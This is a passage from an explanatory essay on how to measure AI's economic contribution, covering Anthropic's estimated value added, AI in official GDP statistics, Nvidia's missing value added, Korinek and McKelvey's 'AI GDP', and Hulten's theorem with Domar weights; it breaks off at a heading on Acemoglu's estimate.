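The $8.8 billion between this figure and the ceiling is what Anthropic spent on everything except compute, pay and the matched donations. Fees to cloud companies for selling Claude are an important part of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Press coverage has not given the filing's total for partner fees, but the earlier estimate of 6 to 10 per cent of revenue would make them $2 billion to $3.3 billion over nine months. If the cloud companies kept 25 cents of every dollar of marketplace sales, as in the earlier illustration,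 and marketplaces still supplied 48 per cent of revenue, the fees would be about $4 billion.

Subtracting the lowest of these estimates reduces the ceiling to $12.4 billion. The remaining $5 billion to $7 billion of other costs would include advertising, contractors, offices and professional advice, nearly all of which are intermediate inputs. Exceptions might include depreciation and production taxes, which belong in value added; legal settlements, which are transfers; and purchased data, which can count as an investment if the company will use it for years.

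Depreciation is probably small, since Anthropic had bought little equipment by the middle of the year. The published figures don't give the other amounts. If we assume that all these items together come to no more than $1 billion, value added is $5.6 billion to $6.6 billion, or 17 to 20 per cent of revenue. EconoTimes reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over 12 months. At 17 per cent, value added would be about $1.1 million per employee.

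Value added followed a different quarterly pattern from revenue and profit. If pay was the same in each of the first two quarters, value added was about zero in the first, $2.6 billion in the second and $3.1 billion in the third. Anthropic therefore had $4.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter but almost no value added, because nearly all the money went to suppliers. Between the second and third quarters, value added rose by about a fifth while an operating profit of about $1 billion turned into a loss of $0.6 billion, because donations are deducted from operating profit but not from value added.

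Estimating the whole of 2026 requires a forecast of the last quarter. If Anthropic's run rate stayed at October's $81 billion through December, revenue for the quarter would be about $20 billion. If the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October, revenue would be about $22 billion. With value added at 15 to 20 per cent of revenue, close to its share in the first half and the third quarter, the last quarter would contribute $3 billion to $4.4 billion. Anthropic's value added for the year would then be roughly $9 billion to $11 billion, on revenue of $53 billion to $55 billion.

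Counting training as an investment raises the estimate and makes it much less certain, because Anthropic doesn't report how it divides compute between training and serving. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that training used 60 per cent of compute, while a gross margin of 70 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 would leave about 37 per cent for training. Korinek and McKelvey's assumption of an equal split lies between the two. These shares imply that training used $7 billion to $11.3 billion of compute in nine months. Research staff might account for a third to two-thirds of pay, which would add $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion.

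| Anthropic, $ billion | January to September 2026 | Whole of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 33.2 | 53 to 55 |
| Value added, training as a running cost | 5.6 to 6.6 | 9 to 11 |
| Value added, training as an investment | 14 to 21 | 22 to 34 |

The annual figures in the last row assume that compute costs stay at their third-quarter share of 58 per cent of revenue in the fourth quarter, and that pay stays at $1.7 billion. The upper figures for nine months exceed the $14.4 billion ceiling because the ceiling applies only when training is counted as a running cost.

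Under either treatment, these figures reflect Anthropic renting nearly all its computers. In the invented example, three-quarters of the rent covered depreciation and capital cost. If the same proportion applied to Anthropic's $18.8 billion of compute expense, owning every machine would have raised its value added over nine months by about $14 billion. Even with training treated as a running cost, value added would have been about $20 billion instead of $6 billion, with no change in sales. As Anthropic buys more of its own chips, some of that $14 billion will move from its hosts' value added to its own, and a forecaster who follows only Anthropic could mistake the transfer for growth in AI.

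## AI in official GDP and in proposed accounts for the AI sector

Anthropic's value added is part of American GDP, but no official table shows it separately. Statisticians group it with that of other software and computer services firms, many of which have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much AI contributes to GDP, economists have to decide which spending or industries to count as AI. Their estimates of AI's share of economic growth in 2025 range from almost none to most.

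### Where AI purchases appear in GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up what final users spend:

```
GDP = consumption + investment + government spending
      + exports − imports
```

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other items include foreign goods. If an American cloud company buys a $100 server made in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $100, so American GDP stays the same. The subtraction only removes what Mexico produced and doesn't mean that the purchase harms the American economy.

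Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace AI purchases through these items. The examples below are mostly theirs.

| Purchase | Where it appears in US GDP |
|---|---|
| A household subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumption |
| A company subscribes to ChatGPT for its staff | Not in final spending, because it is an intermediate input |
| The Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government spending |
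| A foreign firm rents Google's computers in the United States | Exports |
| OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud | Investment, as research and development |
| A cloud company builds and equips a data centre | Investment, minus the imported equipment |

Suppose the baker from the bread economy starts paying $10 a year for an AI service that predicts demand, and still sells $700 of bread. Final spending, and so GDP, stays at $700. The baker's value added falls from $400 to $390, while the AI developer and its suppliers gain $10. GDP rises only if the predictions help the baker produce more, or if they free up staff or flour that someone else uses. Sales of AI to businesses can therefore grow quickly for years while GDP hardly changes.

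Some business purchases of AI count as investment rather than intermediate inputs. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), written for the BEA, works through several cases, which are summarised in New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026). When a telephone company commissions an AI application for customer service, the application counts as software investment. A short licence that a software firm buys for an AI code generator is an intermediate input, even if both products use the same model.

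Economists disagree about how much AI output goes to final users. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share does, because firms outside the industry are still at an early stage of adoption. Korinek and McKelvey treat most of it as an input to other production. Anthropic's accounts support Korinek and McKelvey's view for paid model use, since nearly half its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from cloud marketplaces, which sell to businesses. But Carpinelli and colleagues also count exports and computing for research as final use, so their assumption may be more accurate for data centres than for AI developers.

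### How much AI added to growth in 2025

American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, while imports of computers grew at rates of 236, 47 and 24 per cent. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting them. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

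They also measured technology's contribution by summing the value added of three industries: computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet publishing, and computer systems design. By this method, technology contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. Computer systems design alone contributed 0.38 points in the second quarter.

The value-added figures are higher partly because they include the services that existing data centres sell, whereas the expenditure figures cover only new investment. Both also include a lot of technology that has little to do with AI, such as office computers and ordinary software.

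Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the bank Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero". Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports both figures. Subtracting imports explains much of the difference. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, technology investment accounts for a little under 30 per cent of growth in the first half after imports, and the value-added method gives about 40 per cent. (These shares are unstable because GDP shrank in the first quarter.)

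In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. According to their figures, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), this spending added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14.

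Other analysts find a larger effect for the whole year. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 points in 2025 as officially measured, and would have contributed 0.6 if the BEA had measured it fully. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to "true" GDP since 2022, of which official statistics had captured $45 billion (reported in Fortune, 2025).

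| Estimate | Period | Contribution to annual growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues, technology investment after imports | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, value added of technology industries | First two quarters of 2025 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.14 |
| Hatzius | 2025 | About 0 |
| Morningstar, as officially measured | 2025 | 0.4 |
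| Goldman Sachs, as officially measured | Since 2022 | 0.1 |
| Goldman Sachs, "true" GDP | Since 2022 | 0.3 |

Software probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Investment in computers and net imports of computers have risen almost in step, so an estimate of AI's contribution that counts only hardware will be close to zero. Carpinelli and colleagues include software, on which American firms spend roughly three times as much as on computer hardware. Including all of it overstates AI's contribution, because firms would have bought much of that software without AI, but an estimate with no software omits the products that AI developers and their customers write.

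### The missing value added of Nvidia

Subtracting imports also removes some American production by mistake. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) finds that official GDP omits most of the value added by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. It estimates that the omission has lowered measured annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points in recent quarters.

Nvidia designs chips in the United States and pays foreign companies such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them. It sells the chips to foreign firms that assemble servers and sell them to American data centres. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000. The server maker charges an American customer $50,000 for the chip once it is inside a server.

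| Dollars per chip | What should appear in US GDP | What does appear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investment by the American data centre | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Exports, for Nvidia's value added | 30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| **Contribution to GDP** | 30,000 | 0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so subtracting imports removes it. An export of the same amount should add it back, but customs officials record only goods that cross the American border, and Nvidia's chips are already abroad when it sells them. No licence fee appears among exports of intellectual property either, because TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for the designs.

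This error arises when a company makes, changes and sells a product abroad, with no separate payment for the design. Many American companies manufacture abroad without causing it. When Apple imports an iPhone and sells it in the United States, the import price covers only what Apple paid the manufacturer, so Apple's markup counts as American value added.

The evidence that this value is missing from US GDP is fairly strong. Epoch AI checked exports of goods, intellectual property and services, as well as "merchanting", in which a firm buys and resells goods abroad without changing them. It didn't find Nvidia's markup in any of these categories. The BEA confirmed that it doesn't have the data to record such sales. Taiwan's accounts correctly exclude the markup, so it is also missing from the sum of all countries' GDP.

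The size of the gap is less certain. Epoch AI approximated the missing value with the operating income Nvidia booked in the United States, which averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. This may be too high if some chips enter the country at cost, or too low because operating income leaves out some American expenses of managing production. Goldman Sachs and Morningstar each estimated that measured growth was 0.2 points too low, though their corrections may cover more than Nvidia.

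BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts annualised growth at 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 per cent in the third. An extra 0.3 percentage points would raise those rates by about a seventh and a fourteenth respectively. Epoch AI calculates that the error could reach almost two points by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially. If that income levels off at a high level, measured GDP will still be too low, but its growth rate will be roughly correct again.

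International guidelines from 2025 call for counting such sales as American exports, though the change could take years. Gross domestic income, which adds up pay, profits and production taxes instead of spending, already includes Nvidia's American profits. In theory it equals GDP, so leaving the chip sales out of GDP should make GDP the lower of the two. But in the first quarter of 2026 gross domestic income was 0.9 per cent lower than GDP, so other errors must have outweighed the missing sales.

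### Counting a chip and the services it yields

GDP includes what Nvidia spends on designing a chip, as research investment, but leaves out the income from the finished design. Epoch AI compares this to counting the construction of a furniture factory but not the furniture. GDP normally counts both, just as it counts both a chip and the computing the chip supplies.

Suppose a cloud company buys a $30 chip that lasts three years. Households pay $20 a year for the AI service that runs on it, and there are no other costs. The chip loses $10 in value each year. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus depreciation.

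| Dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Household spending on the AI service | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| GDP, chip made at home | 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| NDP, chip made at home | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| GDP, chip imported | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| NDP, chip imported | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If the chip is made domestically, GDP over the three years is $90, although households received only $60 of services. The extra $30 is the chip, which GDP includes once when the cloud company buys it and again in the price of the services, because that price has to cover the chip's cost. Statisticians subtract flour as an intermediate input when the baker uses it up, but they don't subtract the chip from GDP because it lasts for more than a year. NDP removes the double counting by subtracting the chip's value as it wears out.

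If the chip is imported, its purchase doesn't add to GDP, but GDP still overstates the country's gain. The cloud company pays a foreign producer $30 and receives $60 from households, leaving only $30 of income at home, which is the amount NDP correctly shows.

The difference between GDP and NDP matters for AI because chips become obsolete quickly. Replacing $300 billion of buildings that last 30 years costs $10 billion a year, while replacing $300 billion of chips that last three years costs $100 billion a year. If a country makes its own chips, that spending adds to GDP every year but not to NDP, because it only keeps the stock of chips constant.

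Carpinelli and colleagues likewise expect data centres to have large effects on gross income and much smaller effects on net income over the long run. They add that older chips can be moved to less demanding tasks, which extends their useful life and lessens the problem.

They estimate that installing a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Cloud companies charged $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent such a rack in October 2025, and running it cost about $0.2 million. They conclude that a data centre can recover its cost in about a year, and that sales of its services could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did.

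That conclusion depends on prices and on who buys the services. The rents are list prices, and large customers negotiate discounts. At half the lowest list price, the rack would take almost a year and a half to pay for itself. Computing sold to businesses as an intermediate input would also add less to GDP than the value of its sales, as with the baker's $10.

### Official work on measuring AI

None of the BEA's working papers on AI estimates AI's share of GDP. The 2025 paper on production explains where AI appears in the existing accounts. Two papers from 2026, including *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), cover industries that use AI.

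Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2021. According to New Space Economy, total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) grew about two percentage points a year faster in the industries that used AI most. When they classified industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the productivity result was weaker.

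The later paper, Highfill and Samuels's *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that prices rose about 2.3 points a year more slowly in industries that used AI heavily. Lower labour and materials costs accounted for part of the difference. These are associations, and industries that adopted AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect their productivity and prices. If AI did cause the changes, the benefits would appear in the value added of AI's users or in lower prices for their customers, not in AI developers' accounts.

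A July 2026 working paper, which TechInformed summarises, uses a Census Bureau survey to compare businesses' expected use of AI with their reported use six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. These figures count a business that asks a chatbot one question the same as one that spends millions on AI. The paper also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

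To measure the size of the AI sector, statisticians would need a *satellite account*, a separate table that gathers one activity from across the standard industries. The BEA has produced such accounts for the marine economy, which made up 1.8 per cent of American GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which made up 10 per cent. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, describe three steps:

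1. Choose the product categories that contain AI, such as chips, software, computer services and research.
2. Estimate how much of each category is AI.
3. Use tables of what each industry makes and buys to calculate the sector's output, value added, employment and pay.

The second step is the hardest. The BEA's tables have no category that contains only AI products, although they are detailed enough to have three for powered circular saw blades for woodworking. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and surveys of research spending have not consistently included questions about AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with company filings, commercial data and figures on occupations such as data scientist. Statisticians would also have to decide whether building a data centre counts as producing AI.

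The third step could produce a large error even if the second went well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. They probably account for a smaller share of the industry's value added because they buy so much computing. If statisticians assumed that Anthropic's value added was 60 per cent of its output, as it might be for a conventional software company, they would estimate $20 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The estimate from Anthropic's accounts, with training treated as a running cost, was about $6 billion.

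The BEA's director announced in June that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora, 2026). Britain's Office for National Statistics is also compiling an AI account, which it describes in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey see their estimates as building blocks for a satellite account. They also propose a more unusual measure, "AI GDP", which treats all American data centres and AI research labs as if they were on one island. The island imports workers and electricity from the rest of the economy, sells the answers its models produce, and trains new models, which count as investment. AI GDP is the value of the island's final products minus its imports.

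Buying chips has no direct effect on AI GDP. The accounts treat the AI sector as a separate economy that imports its chips, so each purchase raises investment and imports by the same amount, and the two cancel out because GDP subtracts imports. Nvidia's profits therefore count toward the outside economy, and a chip adds to AI GDP only through the computing it later supplies.

Korinek and McKelvey convert projections of data centres' electricity use into hours of work by each type of chip. They multiply these hours by the lowest contract price for renting that type of chip, which gives $219.2 billion of computing for 2025. Much of this is imputed rent, like the rent that national accountants assign to people who own their homes. Google, for example, doesn't pay rent for its own chips, but the estimate includes what renting them would have cost.

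There is little data on how companies divide computing between training and serving users, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split. They value training at its computing cost and estimate revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the computing cost of serving users. The markup covers the return on the models and on the software around them. They then subtract the island's imports of labour and electricity.

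| AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Computing for training | +109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | +164.4 |
| Data centre labour | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | 250.7 |

The total grew by about 145 per cent, from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $102.5 billion in 2024. Korinek and McKelvey compare the 2025 figure to the revenue of American passenger airlines. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the 2025 figure is net of inputs and airline revenue is not.

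AI GDP is designed to measure income from machines and models, so it treats labour as an import and subtracts the pay of the people who build and run them. This makes it closer to gross operating surplus than to value added, despite its name. In the previous section's invented example, the developer and its host together had $120 of value added when training counted as an investment. Subtracting the $35 the developer paid its staff leaves $85 of AI GDP.

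### Changing the assumptions

Korinek and McKelvey's calculation fits into one formula. Let *C* be the value of all computing, *s* the share that serves users, and *m* the markup factor. Labour for AI services is 10 per cent of serving costs, while electricity and data centre labour together cost $12.3 billion. Then

```
AI GDP = C × [1 + s × (m − 1.1)] − 12.3
```

The table changes one assumption at a time. The calculations are original and use Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025.

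| Change | AI GDP, $ billion |
|---|---:|
| None | 251 |
| 30 per cent of computing serves users | 233 |
| 70 per cent of computing serves users | 268 |
| No markup (*m* = 1) | 196 |
| Revenue twice the cost of serving (*m* = 2) | 306 |
| Gross margin of 70 per cent (*m* = 3.33) | 452 |
| Rental prices a quarter lower | 185 |
| Training treated as a running cost | 141 |

The equal split of computing between training models and serving users is the least certain assumption, but changing it would alter AI GDP only slightly. A dollar of computing adds $1 to AI GDP if it trains a model and $1.40 if it serves users, before electricity is subtracted.

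The markup has a larger effect. A factor of 1.5 implies a gross margin of 33 per cent, the same as OpenAI's reported margin for 2025 and a little below Anthropic's 40 per cent. The factor is therefore reasonable for those developers in that year, but it may be too low for 2026 if Anthropic's margin has risen to around 70 per cent, as some analysts estimate. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins have stayed roughly constant, so their method would also understate the sector's growth if margins have risen.

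The total also depends on treating training as an investment, which accounts for $110 billion of the $251 billion, or 44 per cent.

AI GDP is also a gross measure, so it doesn't subtract the depreciation of chips. In the invented example, depreciation was $35 of every $60 of rent. If the same proportion applied here, chips would have lost $128 billion of their value in 2025, leaving $123 billion of AI GDP. If each model also lasted only a year, subtracting the $45 billion of computing used for training in 2024 would leave $78 billion. These assumptions are invented, but chips and models both lose value fast enough to make net AI GDP much smaller than gross.

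### Why AI GDP is so far above developers' revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic recognised a combined $17.7 billion of revenue in 2025, so AI GDP was about 14 times as large. Most of the difference arises because AI GDP also covers computing used by other companies. Anthropic's compute expense was about $7.4 billion that year, and OpenAI paid about $17 billion to Microsoft, mostly for computing. These two amounts equal roughly 11 per cent of the $219 billion of computing in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. Eleven per cent of AI GDP is $28 billion, about 1.6 times the two companies' revenue. The remaining $223 billion comes from other companies' use of computing.

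Those companies include Google, Meta and thousands of businesses that rent AI chips to run their own models. When Google uses its own chips to add an AI answer to a search page, it makes no sale that would count as AI revenue. Korinek and McKelvey still count the computing and add the markup. Even deduplicated revenue, which Exponential View put at $110 billion for the 12 months to June 2026, leaves out most of this in-house use.

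Proponents of AI GDP see its inclusion of free use as an advantage. Revenue leaves out free services even when they are valuable, and a free chatbot lowers a developer's value added in the official accounts. AI GDP counts the chatbot's answers as output. But it values them at 1.5 times what they cost to produce, without any evidence that users would pay that much. AI GDP would also rise if data centres ran chips on projects nobody wanted.

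### Real growth of 2,600 per cent a year

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate how fast AI GDP grew after adjusting for falling prices and better models. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell by about 97 per cent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, which reduces the gain to a factor of 16. Spending on serving models grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so the quantity of AI services grew by a factor of about 39:

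```
2.4 × 16 ≈ 39
```

Training output grew about ninefold, because the amount of computing tripled and better algorithms made each unit roughly three times as effective. Combining these figures and subtracting imports, which grew more slowly, gives real growth in AI GDP of about 2,600 per cent in both 2024 and 2025.

The estimated growth of AI services depends far more on the adjustment for prices and quality than on the amount spent. Korinek and McKelvey note that a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 per cent a year is exceptional in official statistics, even for semiconductors. Using a fall of 30 per cent instead of 94 per cent would reduce estimated growth in 2025 from 3,800 per cent to about 250 per cent.

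Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that the adjustment measures what models can do rather than what buyers gain from them. Extra speed and ability may be worth less and less to users once a model is good enough for their work. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain and add that people sometimes use powerful models for simple tasks.

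The objection is especially strong against the level of real AI GDP. In 2023 dollars, real AI GDP for 2025 is $31.2 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023. This figure values the AI services of 2025 at 2023 prices, at which customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of them. It can describe growth in capacity, but it does not measure AI's share of the economy.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate that the quality improvements would have added at most two percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of them had passed directly into final goods. They expect AI's growth to become more visible in GDP if AI begins to replace workers across the economy, because buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models, and the price might fall more slowly.

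## When sales are the right measure of effect on total output

An industry's sales divided by GDP measures how much total output rises when the industry becomes more productive. Economists call this ratio the industry's *Domar weight*. It differs from the industry's share of GDP, but it provides the best argument for judging AI by gross revenue.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry has this effect:

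```
percentage rise in total output
   ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × percentage rise in its productivity
```

If productivity rises in several industries, the effect on total output is the sum of their contributions. Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs, including those an industry buys from other firms.

In the bread economy, the miller sells $300 of flour and GDP is $700, so the miller's Domar weight is 43 per cent. If the miller learns to get a tenth more flour from the same wheat, staff and mill, the extra flour is worth $30, and GDP rises by about $30, or 4.3 per cent. A calculation based on the miller's value added of $200 would give only $20. It would miss the other $10 because value added excludes the cost of the wheat, and the miller now gets more out of the farmer's work as well as out of the mill's own staff and equipment.

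Value added also gives the right answer, but only if productivity is measured by the growth in value added. When the baker gets a tenth more bread from the same inputs, sales rise by $70, and value added rises from $400 to $470, or 17.5 per cent. Multiplying that by the baker's 57 per cent share of GDP gives 10 per cent, the same as the sales method. Multiplying the 10 per cent gain in output from the same inputs by the value-added share would understate the effect. For Anthropic, whose value added is about 17 to 20 per cent of revenue when training counts as a running cost, the result would be five or six times too small.

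The Domar weights of the farmer, miller and baker are 14, 43 and 100 per cent, which sum to 157 per cent. If all three became 10 per cent more productive, GDP would rise by about 15.7 per cent. A total above 100 per cent is correct here because every loaf benefits from the improvements at all three stages, but it would be double counting if used to measure size.

The same holds when a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays $60 of that to a developer, and the developer pays $30 of its share to a host for compute. If only the developer becomes 10 per cent more productive, the gain is $6. If all three firms do, the gain is $19, which is 10 per cent of their summed revenue of $190, the total that deduplication was meant to correct. A forecaster interested in the effect of better models should use the developer's $60 in revenue, not the $30 it keeps after paying for compute.

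Unlike value added, sales also do not depend on whether a developer rents or owns its computers. The hypothetical developer with $100 of revenue has $30 of value added if it rents them and $75 if it owns them. Its sales are $100 either way, so a 10 per cent productivity gain is worth $10 in both cases.

### What AI sales of $200 billion imply

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) states the theorem for world GDP and treats the result as a long-run effect, after the whole economy has adjusted. In its example, when a technology that accounts for 20 per cent of all spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, total output falls by 2 per cent.

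With world GDP at about $120 trillion, AI sales of $200 billion have a Domar weight (sales divided by GDP) of 0.17 per cent. A 10 per cent productivity gain in AI would therefore raise world output by 0.017 per cent, or $20 billion a year.

For a doubling of productivity, multiplying $200 billion by 100 per cent would give $200 billion, but the theorem covers only small changes. A doubling is better treated as a series of small gains. Each 1 per cent gain adds about $2 billion, and it takes about 70 of them, compounded, to double productivity. If AI's share of spending stays the same throughout, the total is

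```
$200 billion × ln 2 ≈ $139 billion
```

or 0.12 per cent of world output. If AI sales were $1 trillion, both results would be about five times as large. A doubling would then add a little under 0.6 per cent to world output, which is large for one industry but far from an industrial revolution.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

David Baqaee, an economist at UCLA, explains in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021) why this simple formula works. In a competitive economy, firms sell at the cost of producing one more unit, so what a firm spends on an input shows how much that input contributes to its output. This pricing also means that workers and machines are already where they are worth most, so moving a few between firms barely changes total output. Economists can therefore calculate the effect of a small productivity gain as if workers and machines stayed where they were.

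Strictly, the theorem concerns productivity across the whole economy. It applies to GDP as well if the amount of labour is fixed. GDP can rise further if higher productivity leads firms to invest more.

AI fits none of these conditions well. It causes large changes in productivity, developers charge well above the cost of producing one more answer, and AI may change how much people work.

### Large changes alter the weights

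Walmart and American electricity producers have about the same Domar weight, so the theorem gives them the same importance. But shoppers can go to another store if Walmart has trouble, while most firms can't do without electricity. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the theorem to cover this difference. A large shock to an industry changes its sales share, and therefore its weight in the theorem.

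Baqaee and Farhi's best-known application is the oil crisis of the 1970s. As oil became scarce, its price rose so much that its share of spending increased even though people used less. The working-paper version, Baqaee and Farhi (2017), estimates the loss of world output at 0.23 per cent using oil's initial weight, and at 0.61 per cent when the change in that weight is included.

When a productivity gain makes a product cheaper but customers hardly buy more of it, the industry's share of spending falls, and each further gain adds less to total output. The effect of further gains grows instead if customers buy so much more that total spending on the product rises.

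The table shows how much this could matter for AI. It is an original calculation that starts from $200 billion of sales and assumes that workers and machines can move freely between AI and other industries. The number *σ* is the percentage by which customers increase their use of AI when its price falls by 1 per cent. If *s* is AI's initial share of spending and *A* is the factor by which its productivity rises, output grows by a factor of

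```
[1 − s + s × A^(σ − 1)]^(1 / (σ − 1))
```

or *A* to the power *s* when *σ* is 1.

| Response of AI use to price (*σ*) | Gain in output from a doubling, $ billion | Gain from a tenfold rise, $ billion | AI sales after the tenfold rise, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (customers use the same amount) | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| 1 (spending stays the same) | 139 | 461 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
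| 3 | 300 | 9,500 | 18,500 |

For a 10 per cent productivity gain, the results in all four rows are between $18 billion and $21 billion. For a tenfold gain, the largest result is more than 50 times the smallest. Today's AI revenue is therefore a good guide to the effect of the next small improvement, but a poor one for several years of progress.

The last column also shows that later revenue can understate or overstate the gain in output. In the first row, AI sales fall to $20 billion although AI has added $180 billion to output. In the bottom row, sales are almost twice the gain in output because some of the money spent on AI used to go to other products.

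AI revenue has grown while the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, which suggests that *σ* is above 1. But part of the growth would have happened even if prices had not fallen, as firms learned what the models could do, so comparing the two trends exaggerates how strongly customers respond to price.

The answer may also differ between one developer and the whole industry. Baqaee and Farhi's review of the evidence finds that firms within an industry tend to be good substitutes for one another, while the products of different industries tend to be needed together. An improvement at Anthropic can win customers from OpenAI, so Anthropic's sales may respond strongly even if total demand for AI does not. Over long periods, because different industries' products are needed together, spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, which holds back growth. They calculate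 that this reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

### How easily AI replaces labour

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three groups of workers. AI can fully replace the first group, such as those who do routine coding or translation. The second group, such as engineers, is needed to build AI, and the third is neither replaceable by AI nor needed to build it. As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, the price of AI equals the wage of the workers it replaces. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does that wage.

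Hulten's formula still holds in this model for each small step, but AI's share of GDP keeps rising. In one of Jackson and Kanik's numerical examples, only engineers build AI, and the three groups are equally large and equally important in producing final goods. When AI first becomes worth using, its sales are zero, so its Domar weight is zero and the formula gives no gain from further progress. Solving their equations for a doubling of productivity from that point gives 4 per cent more total output and AI sales of 11 per cent of GDP. A second doubling raises output by another 12 per cent, whereas holding the weight fixed at 11 per cent would give 8 per cent.

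In this example, AI's sales can't rise above a third of GDP, the share that replaceable workers earned before AI. If AI could replace only workers who earned 5 per cent of GDP, its sales would stay below 5 per cent of GDP however good it became.

The model shows that small sales early on don't rule out a large effect later. Its AI sector buys nothing from other firms, so the sector's revenue equals its value added, and the model can't show whether revenue is the better measure.

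### Prices above cost

When an industry charges markups, its sales no longer match its production costs, so they no longer measure how much a productivity gain adds to total output. Suppose AI sales are $200 billion and serving customers costs $60 billion, a gross margin of 70 per cent. If serving becomes 10 per cent more productive and developers keep their prices and output unchanged, the economy saves about $6 billion of resources, not the $20 billion that the theorem predicts.

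If the developers pass the saving on, the gain can be much larger. With *σ* at 2, prices fall by about 10 per cent and customers use about 20 per cent more AI, worth $40 billion at the old prices. Producing the extra AI takes only $12 billion of resources, so society gains $28 billion from the expansion, plus the $6 billion of savings. The total is $34 billion, well above the theorem's $20 billion. With *σ* at 1, the two errors cancel out and the gain is $20 billion.

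A high gross margin means that customers pay more for one more answer than it costs to produce, which is what matters for the theorem. The margin is not necessarily monopoly profit, since developers also have to pay for training. But EconomicDynamics reports that the theorem holds with fixed costs such as training only if the market is efficient overall, which there is generally no reason to expect.

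Jackson and Kanik also consider an AI company with no competitors. It charges more and produces less than competing companies would, so AI spreads more slowly and total output is lower. High revenue per unit of AI can therefore mean that the economy is getting less out of the technology than it could.

Markups have a large effect even outside AI. Baqaee's essay cites an estimate that eliminating them would have raised American productivity by about 20 per cent in 2015. The theorem's assumption that prices equal cost was therefore already a rough approximation.

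### Acemoglu's estimate

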